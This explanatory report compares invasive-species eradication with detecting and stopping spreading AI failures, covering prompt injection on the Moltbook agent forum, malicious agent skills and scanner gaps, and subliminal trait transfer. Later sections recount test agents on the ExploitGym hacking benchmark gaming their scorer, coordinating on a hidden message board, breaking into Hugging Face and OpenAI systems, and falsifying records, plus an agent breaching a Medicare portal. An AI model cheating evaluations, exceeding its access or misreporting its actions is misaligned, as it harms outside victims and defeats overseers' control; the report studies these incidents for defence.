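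### Moltbook and its exposed database

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where AI agents wrote the posts and people were only supposed to watch. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues) reports that the site grew from 149 to 27,269 agents in nine days.

Two researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, collected 19,802 posts from the first three days, nearly half of all posts on the site at the time. Their *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) counts 506 posts (2.6%) with hidden instructions for agents, such as to vote for a post or follow an account. One account wrote 60 of these, almost all identical. The report does not give its rule for deciding what counted as a hidden instruction, and the rate depends on that rule. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) puts the rate at about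 10% in a larger collection.

Neither count measures how many agents obeyed. Zenity Labs, a security research group, tested this by publishing ordinary-looking posts with a link to its own harmless website. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents* reports that more than 1,000 agents visited within a week. Crude hidden commands did not work, so a filter that searched for them would remove the least effective posts and might leave the persuasive ones.

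Moltbook's founder had an AI write all of the site's code, and nobody had set rules limiting who could use the database. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how researchers found a key in the site's public code that let them read and change the whole database. The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages, some containing passwords for other services. Moltbook's first repairs protected the private data but still let anyone edit any post. The operator fixed this about three hours after Wiz first made contact. Until then, an attacker could have put an instruction into a popular post and reached every agent that read it.

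The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents. The site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave that way. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that agents read a lot of hostile text, but weak evidence that they spread it by themselves.

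### What scans catch and miss

ClawHub uses three scanners. VirusTotal checks files with about 70 antivirus products. A second tool searches for risky patterns in code and text. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, uses a language model to assess the instructions a skill contains for an agent. ClawHub's automated review combines their results with other information, such as who published the skill.

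Koc and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, compared the scanners with the final verdicts.

| Final verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Pattern search flagged | SkillSpector flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4% | 3% | 33% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 13% | 12% | 75% |
| Malicious | 206 | 73% | 13% | 7% |

VirusTotal is best at recognising malware in attached files. SkillSpector detects skills that request too much authority, but it also flags a third of the clean ones. The final verdict also came from a language model, so the table compares automated judgements with each other and doesn't show how often they are correct.

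Xiong and Zhang had two security specialists judge 180 skills without seeing the scan results. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that the specialists flagged, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern search 22%. For comparison, routine inspection of live plants caught about 28% of infested shipments. The specialists also flagged 24% of the skills that had passed all three scans. However, they flagged any skill that needed human review, a much broader category than malicious skills, and the 180 skills came from only 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive.

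*MalSkills* tested six tools on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills. The tools caught between 4% and 96% of the malicious skills. A Cisco tool caught 96% but also flagged 23% of the harmless skills. The paper's own tool caught 92% and wrongly flagged 5%.

At that false-alarm rate, a scan of the team's full collection of 150,108 skills should have produced about 7,500 false alarms. It produced only 220, along with 400 correct detections. The harmless skills in the test were probably harder to judge than typical ones, because the team had chosen popular skills. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the tool missed in the full collection. Of the 400 it found, 262 were in registries that already had security checks.

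A scan also misses anything harmful outside the files it reads. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a tool that scores a skill's main text file and sends high scorers to a person, but the tool does not cover behaviour found only in attached code. Other skills look harmless when scanned and fetch something harmful later. Stricter scanning would produce more warnings, and users will probably learn to ignore warnings that are too common. According to *Context Matters* (2026), ClawHub's own scanner flagged up to 42% of skills as suspicious, which is probably often enough for this to happen.

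### Why filters miss hidden traits

A better scanner would not prevent subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's unrelated output. A scanner works only if something in an example reveals the trait, but a normal model could have written each of the number lists used in the subliminal learning experiments.

Suppose a model with the trait writes a certain number in 11% of its lists, and a normal model does so in 10%. One list containing that number is almost no evidence of the trait. In 10,000 lists, the number would appear about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. But to notice it, an inspector would need a normal copy of the same model for comparison and would need to know which of many thousands of possible differences to look for. The developer may not know which model wrote the data.

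### Treating everything on a channel

A channel can be treated without anyone identifying which content is harmful. One option is to separate data from instructions. Language models read both as a single stream of text, so a model can follow a sentence in a web page as if it were an order. A developer can let one model read outside text without giving it any tools, and have it pass only fixed kinds of facts, such as a date or a price, to the agent that can act. This would suit Moltbook posts, emails and web pages, but not skills, because the user wants the instructions in a skill. Removing them would make the skill useless, much as heat treatment would kill live plants.

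Another option is to remove executable code from skills. Only about 10% of the skills that Koc and colleagues examined include code files, so most skills would still work. This would block much of the malware that VirusTotal recognises. But Liu and colleagues found that 84% of the weaknesses in the malicious skills they studied were in the plain-language instructions, which would remain. Similarly, model hubs can require file formats that hold only numbers and can't run code, but this wouldn't remove a hidden trait, because the trait is in the numbers.

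Rewording text has done badly in the tests so far, against both Zha and Wang's worm texts and the traits in *Phantom Transfer*.

Signed provenance is a digitally signed record of who made a file and whether anyone has changed it since. ClawHub had proposed signatures for skills but had not introduced them when Koc and colleagues wrote in June. A signature doesn't show that a skill is harmless. The registry rated one skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer as suspicious because it included ways to control a device remotely that its description did not properly disclose.

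Signatures would be more useful for removal. One actor published more than half of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and a registry that had verified its publishers could remove all of that actor's work at once. For training data, a record of origin may be the only practical control, because it lets a developer exclude everything a suspect model wrote without finding the trait.

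Limits on what an agent may install or change have the best experimental support, since OpenClaw's sandbox stopped ClawWorm completely. Like the rules for treating wood packaging, these limits depend on compliance, because the sandbox gives no protection if owners leave it switched off.

A registry could also let agents install only skills that a person has reviewed. In Xiong and Zhang's data, the most popular 1% of skills, about 650, account for 21% of downloads, and the top 10% account for 47%. Reviewing 650 skills is manageable, but the agents' owners would have to approve the remaining skills, which account for 79% of downloads, individually or do without them.

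### A random audit of ClawHub

ClawHub is a good place to start random audits because its skills are public and the registry has already rated most of them. Auditors would sample skills rated clean, just as Australian officers search some passengers again after inspection.

Let N be the number of clean-rated skills and K the number of those that are really malicious. If auditors examine n of them at random, the chance that they miss all K is about

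(1 − n/N)^K

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K))

The table uses the 41,743 clean verdicts from the end of May and assumes that the auditors recognise every malicious skill they examine.

| Malicious skills rated clean | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1,232 |
| 50 | 2,428 |
| 10 | 10,806 |
| 1 | 39,656 |

Reviewing a sample of 2,428 clean-rated skills would be feasible. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every skill, the work would take about 2,400 hours, or a little over a year for one person. If they found six malicious skills, that would imply about 103 among all the clean-rated skills. If the 206 malicious verdicts were also all correct, the registry would be catching about two-thirds of the malicious skills in these two groups, with a 95% interval from 48% to 84%.

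The auditors should also examine about 600 of the 25,504 skills rated suspicious, which remain public. If they found no malicious skills in that sample, they could be 95% confident that the whole group contained no more than about 125.

The reviewers should not see the scan results. They should run each skill on a closed network over several sessions, because Liu and colleagues' 60-second runs missed slower attacks. To test for spread, they could give the agents a harmless marker text and check whether a skill makes them pass it on. They should record risky but honest skills separately from malicious ones, since mixing the two would make the results hard to compare with earlier counts.

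The last row of the table shows that if the registry held only one malicious skill, the reviewers would have to examine 95% of the registry to be 95% sure of finding it, and one skill could be enough to start a worm. The audit measures how well the scans work, but the registry would still need treatments to stop the skills that get through.

Outside auditors also need guaranteed access. While Xiong and Zhang were working, the public archive of ClawHub's skills became unavailable and the registry stopped releasing the text of comments.

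### Channels that nobody controls

Meta has owned Moltbook since March 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). ClawHub's operator can remove a skill or change the rules for publishing one. Other channels have owners who control only part of them. The two registries that Liu and colleagues studied mainly list skills stored in public GitHub repositories, without vetting them centrally. The registries removed all 157 malicious skills that the researchers reported, but removing a listing does not delete installed copies.

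When agents with different owners exchange messages or share files, each owner can restrict only their own agents. The open web has no operator who could remove one model's output from everything developers might later train on, and no one can treat the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. On these channels, protection has to be at the receiving end, in each agent's permissions and each developer's choice of training data.

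## How often do early detection and rapid response succeed?

Screening, inspection and treatment all let some organisms through, so agencies also look for species that have already arrived. Early detection and rapid response (EDRR) means finding a new population while it is small and acting at once to remove it. The aim is eradication, the removal of every individual from an area that is unlikely to be reinvaded soon. Recorded success rates range from 4% to 90%, depending on the organism, the size of the infestation and how the researchers counted.

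### Success rates

The best-known figures come from California, where Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002) studied 53 infestations of 18 weed species over 28 years. According to EPPO's summary, eradication was almost always possible for infestations smaller than one hectare. About 30% of campaigns succeeded between 1 and 100 hectares, and about 25% between 100 and 1,000. Above 1,000 hectares, success was very unlikely with the resources agencies usually commit. With so few infestations in each size class, the difference between 30% and 25% could easily be due to chance.

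*When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) compared 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases in 26 countries. Officials had declared 66 of them (49%) successful. A second paper from the same project, *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, covers 173 campaigns and reports a rate of 51%.

The Global Eradication and Response Database (GERDA) is larger but covers mainly insects. A 2014 analysis by its compilers used 672 programmes against insects and other arthropods that began between 1890 and 2010. Of these, 395 had succeeded, 110 had failed, and the rest were unfinished or had unknown outcomes.

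| Campaigns | Number counted | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates on islands | 872 | 90% |
| Arthropods worldwide (GERDA) | 505 | 78% |
| Invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, larger sample | 173 | 51% |
| Invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, smaller sample | 136 | 49% |
| Plants on the Galápagos Islands | 30 | 13% |
| Weeds in New Zealand, one agency's programmes | 111 | 4% after four to ten years |

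Reported success rates vary partly because researchers count unfinished campaigns differently. Pluess and colleagues counted them as failures, while the GERDA figure excludes them. If GERDA's unfinished and unknown cases also counted as failures, its success rate would drop from 78% to 59%.

Hoffmann (2016) reviewed 316 campaigns against ants and found 144 successes, most of them over small areas. Together they cleared about 9,500 hectares, but one campaign accounted for 8,300 of those, and ants have since reinvaded part of that area. The other 143 successes averaged a little over eight hectares each.

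### What successful campaigns had in common

Pluess and colleagues tested four explanations ecologists often give for success: a fast reaction, a small infestation, good knowledge of the species and an island location. Only the size of the infestation had a clear effect. Campaigns against a single small outbreak, such as one in a greenhouse or a crop field, succeeded most often, but 32% of national campaigns also succeeded.

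Pluess and colleagues found that having a contingency plan made no measurable difference to success. They suspect that success depends on whether an agency carries out its plan, which they could not measure.

The size of the infested area had a weaker effect in GERDA. For every tenfold increase in area, the odds of success fell by a factor of 1.3 (95% interval 1.1 to 1.5). If a campaign on one square kilometre had an 80% chance of success, the same campaign on 100 square kilometres would have about a 70% chance. This estimate probably understates the difficulty of large campaigns, because agencies tend to attempt them only when they have a good method and enough money.

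How easily people could find the species mattered more. The odds of success were about eight times as high for species that are easy to detect, typically because traps baited with a specific scent attract them. Campaigns against flies and moths, many of which respond to such lures, succeeded about 87% of the time, compared with 59% for beetles. Insects that feed inside wood were among the hardest to eradicate. They can live in a tree for years before anyone sees damage, so an outbreak is often large by the time a campaign begins.

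### Which campaigns go unrecorded

Quick successes and abandoned campaigns are both easy to miss. If a nursery inspector destroys a few infested plants and the pest never reappears, there may be no report for a researcher to find. An agency that gives up on a weed may not publish anything either.

Researchers disagree about whether successes or failures are more under-reported. Pluess and colleagues cite the ecologist Simberloff's view that successes often go unnoticed while failures get publicity. Australia's failed attempt to eradicate the varroa mite, for example, got publicity. GERDA's compilers think agencies are reluctant to publicise failures, so GERDA's 78% success rate is probably too high. If GERDA included every success but only half of the failures, the true rate would be 64%.

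Howell's *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* covers all 111 weed eradication programmes that the country's Department of Conservation began between 1998 and 2004. By 2008, only four had cleared every known infestation, 86 were still running, and the department had abandoned the other 21. Nearly half of the 90 programmes it had not abandoned had yet to clear a single infestation.

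Each of the four successful programmes covered less than a hectare in total, but many others of that size made little progress. The best predictor was which local office ran the programme. Howell could only speculate that this was because some offices searched more thoroughly and kept better records. In 35 of the 90 programmes, staff visited fewer than three-quarters of the infestations in an average year.

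The 4% is not a final success rate, because some of the unfinished programmes may have succeeded later. Weeds in natural habitats are also harder to remove than greenhouse pests. But Howell's count shows how different the success rate can be when nobody has selected the cases.

### The conditions for eradication

Bomford and O'Brien (1995), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, found that nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced pest from any continent, despite many attempts. They set out six conditions for deciding whether to attempt eradication.

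- Managers can remove individuals faster than the population replaces them, however many or few are left.
- No new individuals arrive.
- The removal method can reach every individual capable of breeding.
- Managers can detect the species when only a few remain.
- The expected benefits exceed the costs.
- The public and the government support the campaign.

The first three are essential. The others determine whether eradication is a better choice than permanent control.

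To shrink a population that would otherwise double every year, managers have to remove more than half of it each year before it breeds. Similarly, when the reproduction number is 2, a control on spread has to block more than half of all transfers.

Eradication is slow when a team removes only slightly more than the minimum needed to shrink the population. If a population of 1,000 doubles every year, removing 60% a year shrinks it by a fifth annually, and it takes about 31 years to fall to one individual. Removing 90% a year takes a little over four years. A real campaign may slow near the end because the last individuals are the hardest to find. A team that removes 90% of a dense population may find less than half of a sparse one, in which case the population starts to recover.

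The third condition is hard to meet for plants because herbicide kills the visible weed but not the seeds in the soil. Queensland took 39 years to eradicate bitterweed from a site of just over 50 hectares. *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes* (Panetta, 2011) describes a way to estimate a campaign's length from the size of the infested area, the longest time that seeds survive and yearly records of where staff found the weed.

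Of the 21 abandoned programmes in Howell's study, 15 failed because staff had underestimated at the start how far the weed had spread. One team working on butterfly bush found 131 new infestations in four years. Four other programmes ended because the weed kept returning from neighbouring areas or from private land that staff could not enter.

### A seaweed in a California lagoon

*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a tropical seaweed popular in aquariums. In 1984 an unusually hardy strain was growing off Monaco in a patch of about one square metre. Nobody removed it, and by 2000 it had spread along the coasts of six Mediterranean countries.

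In June 2000, divers checking on eelgrass found the same strain in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, north of San Diego. It had probably come from someone's aquarium. Treatment began 17 days after the discovery. Later that summer, people found a second infestation in Huntington Harbour, about 100 kilometres up the coast.

Officials already knew what the seaweed had done in the Mediterranean, and the US government had put the strain on its list of noxious weeds in 1999. Federal, state and local agencies formed a joint team with the power company that owned the lagoon. The company paid for the initial work. The city restricted boating and fishing in the lagoon because a small fragment of the seaweed can grow into a new plant. In 2001 California banned the sale and possession of nine *Caulerpa* species.

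Divers covered each patch with a plastic sheet, sealed the edges and put chlorine underneath. This killed everything under the sheets, which was acceptable because the patches were small and the water was enclosed. Divers found the last plants in 2002, and officials declared the seaweed eradicated in 2006. The campaign cost more than $7 million.

The campaign met all three essential conditions. Divers could reach every plant, chlorine killed the plants faster than they could grow back, and the ban reduced the risk of another release. The aquarium trade remained a threat, though, and in 2021 a related species, *Caulerpa prolifera*, turned up in Newport Bay.

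### Giant hornets in Washington State

The northern giant hornet, which is native to Asia, can destroy a honeybee colony within hours. In December 2019 a resident near Blaine, Washington, on the Canadian border, found a dead one and reported it to the state's Department of Agriculture. Beekeepers had destroyed a nest in Canada that September. Genetic tests later suggested that the Canadian and American hornets came from different countries, so the species had probably arrived at least twice.

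Staff set traps and asked residents to do the same. In October 2020 staff caught live hornets, attached radio transmitters to them and followed one to a nest inside a tree on private land. The owner let the team remove the nest and the tree. The nest held about 500 hornets at various stages of development, nearly 200 of them queens. If the team had found it a few weeks later, many of those queens might have left to mate and start their own nests the next spring.

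The department destroyed three more nests in 2021 and has confirmed no hornets since. State and federal officials declared the species eradicated in December 2024, after three years without a confirmed detection.

The hornet's biology helped. A colony lasts one season, and destroying it before the new queens leave removes all of its potential offspring. The hornet is also large enough for people to notice. Residents supplied about half of the state's confirmed sightings in 2020, which is consistent with GERDA's finding that campaigns do better against species that are easy to detect.

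### Fire ants in Queensland

Queensland's campaign against red imported fire ants began much later in the invasion. Officials identified the ants in February 2001 at two sites in Brisbane, one of them the port, but they had probably been spreading for years. The ants have a painful sting, damage crops and kill small animals. A newly mated queen can fly several kilometres, and people also move nests in soil, turf, hay and mulch.

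Australian governments agreed to spend A$123 million over five years. Staff spread bait that stops queens from producing workers and injected insecticide into the nests they found. State law restricts the movement of materials that can carry the ants and allows officers to enter land and treat it without the owner's consent.

By 2004 the campaign seemed almost finished. In 2013 Keith and Spring used a computer model to reconstruct where undiscovered ant nests had probably been. The number of nests had fallen sharply, as officials thought, but the infestation had kept spreading beyond the searched area. Keith and Spring concluded that searching and treating a slightly larger area would probably have been enough to eradicate the ants.

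In 2017, governments approved another A$411 million over ten years, and later A$593 million for 2023 to 2027. The fire ants reached New South Wales in 2023, and in 2025 staff found them at a coal mine in central Queensland, hundreds of kilometres north of Brisbane. In 2026, 25 years after the ants were discovered, governments are still paying to eradicate them and aim to finish by 2032.

Australia has eradicated the same species from several other places, including Port Botany in Sydney, where it was found in 2014, and Fremantle, where it was found in 2019. Those outbreaks were small. The bait and the biology were much the same in Brisbane, so the most likely reason for the different result is the size of the outbreak when it was found.

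### Yellow-legged hornets in Auckland

The outcome of New Zealand's campaign against the yellow-legged hornet is still uncertain. The hornet eats honeybees and other insects, and has invaded much of western Europe. Biosecurity New Zealand's *Keep an eye out for yellow-legged hornets* (October 2025) reported sightings in the Auckland region and asked the public for photographs.

By mid-September 2026, New Zealand's hornet eradication response had destroyed 77 queens and 132 nests, according to the New Zealand Government's *Hornets’ eradication response enters crucial phase* (2026). Nobody had seen a hornet since April. The public had sent in more than 18,000 reports, or about 136 for every nest. Most must have been false alarms, but they did little harm compared with a missed nest.

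The five months without a hornet are less reassuring because they include the southern winter. News Wire's *Yellow-legged hornet hunt steps up in Auckland* (2026) explains that mated queens spend the winter hidden in sheltered places and emerge in spring to build nests. Clean surveys from spring onwards will therefore be better evidence that the hornets are gone than clean winter surveys.

Search teams have used radio trackers, thermal drones and cameras with AI that recognises the hornets. New Zealand has also begun checking Auckland's waterways for hornet DNA, the first time it has used the method against an insect (Ilanko, 2026, *Using DNA clues to trace invasive hornets*).

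Officials can declare eradication after two years of surveillance without finding a hornet, which would be April 2028 at the earliest, counting from the last sighting. They are also preparing in case eradication fails. The New Zealand Government's *New research to support yellow-legged hornet response* (2026) includes a guide that draws on overseas experience to help beekeepers live with the hornet.

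### How agencies decide that a species is gone

No survey can prove that a species is absent, but repeated clean surveys make survival less likely. Let p be the chance that some individuals survive before the surveys begin, and d the chance that a single survey would find them if they did. After n clean surveys, the chance that the species is still there is

p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p]

If the chance of survival starts at 50% and each survey detects survivors 60% of the time when there are any, one survey that finds none lowers the chance to 29%, two lower it to 14%, and three lower it to about 6%.

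| Chance of survival at the start | Chance that one survey finds a survivor | Chance of survival after three clean surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 34% |
| 90% | 60% | 37% |
| 90% | 20% | 82% |

Detectability matters a great deal at the end of a campaign, as the table shows. Three clean surveys with a method that often misses the species are weak evidence that it is gone, particularly if the campaign looked likely to fail.

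The formula assumes that each survey has a fresh chance of finding the survivors, but every survey will miss a nest in a garden that nobody may enter. Suppose one surviving population in ten is in a place the surveys never reach. Three clean surveys then lower the chance that survivors remain from 50% to only 14%, and more of the same surveys can never bring it below 9%. Searching new places or using a second method, as New Zealand is doing with DNA, is more informative than repeating the same search.

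International practice for most pests is to wait at least two or three generations without a detection before declaring them eradicated. For weeds, the wait also depends on how long seeds survive. In Howell's records, more than 97% of the infestations that reappeared did so within three years of staff recording them as cleared, though many infestations had not been clear for much more than three years. According to EPPO's *Elimination of plants at the site scale*, whether staff can eliminate a plant depends partly on how often they check the site and how long the plant is visible each year.

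Deciding when to stop is partly a question of cost. Another survey is worthwhile if it costs less than

p × d × L

where p is now the current chance of survival and L is the loss avoided by finding the survivors now. With p at 6%, d at 60% and L at $10 million, it pays to spend up to $360,000 on one more survey.

A species that reappears after being declared eradicated may have survived or may have arrived again. Scientists have debated for decades which is true of the Mediterranean fruit fly in California, where agencies have repeatedly declared success and then found more flies. If a small population was there all along, several recorded eradications were failed attempts to eliminate that same population. GERDA's compilers repeated their analysis without this fly and the spongy moth, the two most common targets, and most of their findings held.

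### What delay costs

The evidence that faster responses succeed more often is mixed. Pluess and colleagues found no link between reaction time and success in their smaller sample. This could be partly because delay does its harm by letting the infestation grow, and their main model already accounted for size. But reaction time also failed to predict success when they tested it alone. In the larger sample, reaction time was linked to success, as were the type of organism and the habitat.

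The measurements may be too crude to show whether faster responses succeed more often. When nobody knew the date of arrival, Pluess and colleagues measured the delay from the first record, which leaves out any years when the species spread unnoticed. Agencies had also started 74% of the campaigns in the smaller sample within a year, so there were few slow responses for comparison. A month's delay matters little for a slow-growing shrub, but in Washington it could have let dozens of hornet queens escape.

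The effect of size on cost is clearer. GERDA's compilers had cost figures for 141 programmes and found that area explained about half of the variation. In 2005 US dollars, their equation gives

cost = $0.56 million × A^0.416

where A is the infested area in square kilometres. A typical campaign would cost $0.56 million on one square kilometre, $3.8 million on 100 and $26 million on 10,000. If an infestation doubles in area every year, each year of delay adds about a third to the bill.

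Costs rise more slowly than area, partly because even a small campaign has to pay for staff, traps and planning. Agencies probably also treat large areas less intensively. The equation describes what agencies spent, which was about the same for successes and failures of a given size, so it does not show how much success would have cost. Queensland has spent far more than the usual amount and has not yet succeeded.

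Delay also means an agency needs more evidence of harm before a campaign is worthwhile. Suppose that a newly arrived species would do $10 million of damage if it turned out to be harmful, and that a campaign has an even chance of success however far the species has spread. If it covers one square kilometre, the campaign pays for itself when the chance of harm is above about 11%. If it covers 100 square kilometres, the chance has to be above 76%.

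## How quickly would a spreading AI failure have to be found and stopped?

A failure that copies itself takes 20 doublings to go from one case to about a million. That is 40 days if cases double every two days, and 20 hours if they double every hour. Zhou and Freeman forecast a doubling time of days for copied models, which is close to the slower rate. Instructions passed between agents could spread at the faster rate, because a message is tiny and an agent can send one at any time.

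As in a weed campaign, responders have to remove more than half of a population that doubles in each period, and if they check less often, each check has to remove more. With doubling time T and a time s between checks, they have to remove more than this share each time:

1 − 2^(−s/T)

If cases double every two days, each daily check has to remove 29% of them to keep the total from growing. If they double every six hours, each check has to remove 94%, and if they double every hour, all but one in 17 million.

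Responders can also deal with only so many cases at once. If monitors notice a failure when there are D cases, and the team can handle at most K, the time left to decide and act is

T × log₂(K / D)

Suppose a team can handle 1,000 cases and learns of the failure at 50. If cases double every two days, the team has 8.6 days before they exceed its capacity. If they double every hour, it has 4.3 hours. These estimates are cautious because they assume that the doubling stays steady, and the worm that Guan and colleagues built slowed as it ran out of easy targets.

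### How 1,200 agents came to share a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and had to break into a program through one specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has solved 198 of these tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. All the agents could reach Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them, and some discovered that they could leave notes for each other there. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the resulting message board.

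OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that one agent set up the main board on 8 July and that more than 50 others joined within a few hours. If that took five hours, the number of agents on the board doubled about every 53 minutes. About 1,200 had joined by the end of 13 July, an average of one doubling every 12 or 13 hours over the whole period.

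These rates do not measure how fast agents recruited each other. Some agents found the board on their own while looking for a way to cheat, and the numbers also rose when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

On 10 July an agent posted login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The next day agents broke into the company's servers and shared the method on the board. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They mainly hoped to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could fool the scoring program.

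The agents spread a plan by dividing it into assignments and passing them on in their own words. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some of those agents delegated parts of their work to other agents. But the agents did not create new agents, so the plan could reach only agents that OpenAI had started.

### Who noticed, and what stopped the attack

The July board was not the agents' first.

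| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message on an earlier board | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Responders followed an alert to the board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
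| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory | Responders found the break-in and rebuilt the store |
| 7–8 July | Started a new board | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off network access |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research network | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI and Hugging Face realised that their incidents were connected |

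OpenAI therefore had several chances to act before the attack. In June its monitoring worked and its responders correctly identified the board, but staff let the test continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the board mattered even after the repairs in early July.

Those repairs changed the store but not the agents' behaviour. The model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that the model's training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels. A new board appeared the day after the tests resumed. Howell's weed teams had a similar problem when a weed they had cleared from a site came back from the land next door.

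According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring eventually flagged the attack. Hugging Face published a more detailed account later in July. According to noze's summary of that account, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority and nobody put them together in time.

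The last recorded action came on 13 July, after the security team cut network access. By then the attack was already fading, having fallen from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 the next day. Wijk and colleagues say it faded because many agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators that the researchers identified, and because the attack had produced little that helped to fool the scoring. In this account, Hugging Face's response did less to end the attack than the dates alone suggest.

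OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later was about a separate break-in on OpenAI's network. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the tests, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and gained full control of a machine outside their sandbox.

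The dates for OpenAI's response come from the company itself, because the independent investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and clean-up. Hugging Face's account supports the dates of the attack.

OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors models' reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most severe alerts now page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This shifts the burden of proof. In June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

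OpenAI also says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its search methods after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would not have helped if staff had made the same decision as in June.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

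Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages released in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia.

The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, in an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. They read it about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The agency has a cybersecurity centre that works around the clock, but the email had not gone there. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email arrived. By then, 92 days had passed since the breach, and OpenAI was responsible for 83 of them.

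In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. There is no sign that this agent's behaviour spread, so the slow report probably did little harm, but a warning about behaviour that was spreading could have been delayed in the same way.

### WannaCry's accidental off switch

In May 2017, the WannaCry worm locked files on computers around the world. Because of a flaw, each copy shut down if a certain web address existed. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it to track the worm, without knowing that this would stop it. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it took seven hours to halt the worm. They think worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have done around $100 billion of damage, about 100 times their estimate for WannaCry itself.

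The switch worked quickly because nobody had to find the infected computers, but it did not restore their files. Companies can build a similar control into agents they run themselves, though someone building a worm can leave it out. OpenAI is developing a tool to halt all tests of a given type at once.

### The delays measured in doublings

None of these incidents involved steady doubling. The table shows how far a failure could have grown during each delay if it had doubled at the two rates used earlier.

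| Delay | Length | Doublings at one every two days | Doublings at one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI's alert on 19 July to stopping the first tests | 5.6 hours | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| From WannaCry's release to its off switch | 7 hours | 0.1 | 7 |
| From the Medicare email's arrival to someone reading it | 36 hours | 0.7 | 36 |
| From the first message on the July board to OpenAI's alert | 10.8 days | 5.4 | 260 |
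| From the Medicare breach to OpenAI's record of it | 54 days | 27 | about 1,300 |
| From the Medicare breach to OpenAI's email | 83 days | 42 | about 2,000 |

At the slower rate, the number of cases barely grows if the response comes within hours. Even over the 10.8 days before OpenAI's alert, cases would have multiplied only about 43 times. At the faster rate, any delay of more than 20 hours is too long, and 50 cases would have grown to about 2,400 in OpenAI's 5.6 hours. Under its new target of one hour, half for the notification and half for the decision, they would have grown to 100.

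Campaigns against invasive species take longer in absolute time but are often faster relative to the organism's generation time. Washington State destroyed its first giant hornet nest ten months after the first report, which is less than one hornet generation.

### Where to report a failure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. A failure that doubled every two days would grow about 180-fold in 15 days.

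The definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not qualify. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, because some agents falsified records of their actions, but did so to fool an automated scorer.

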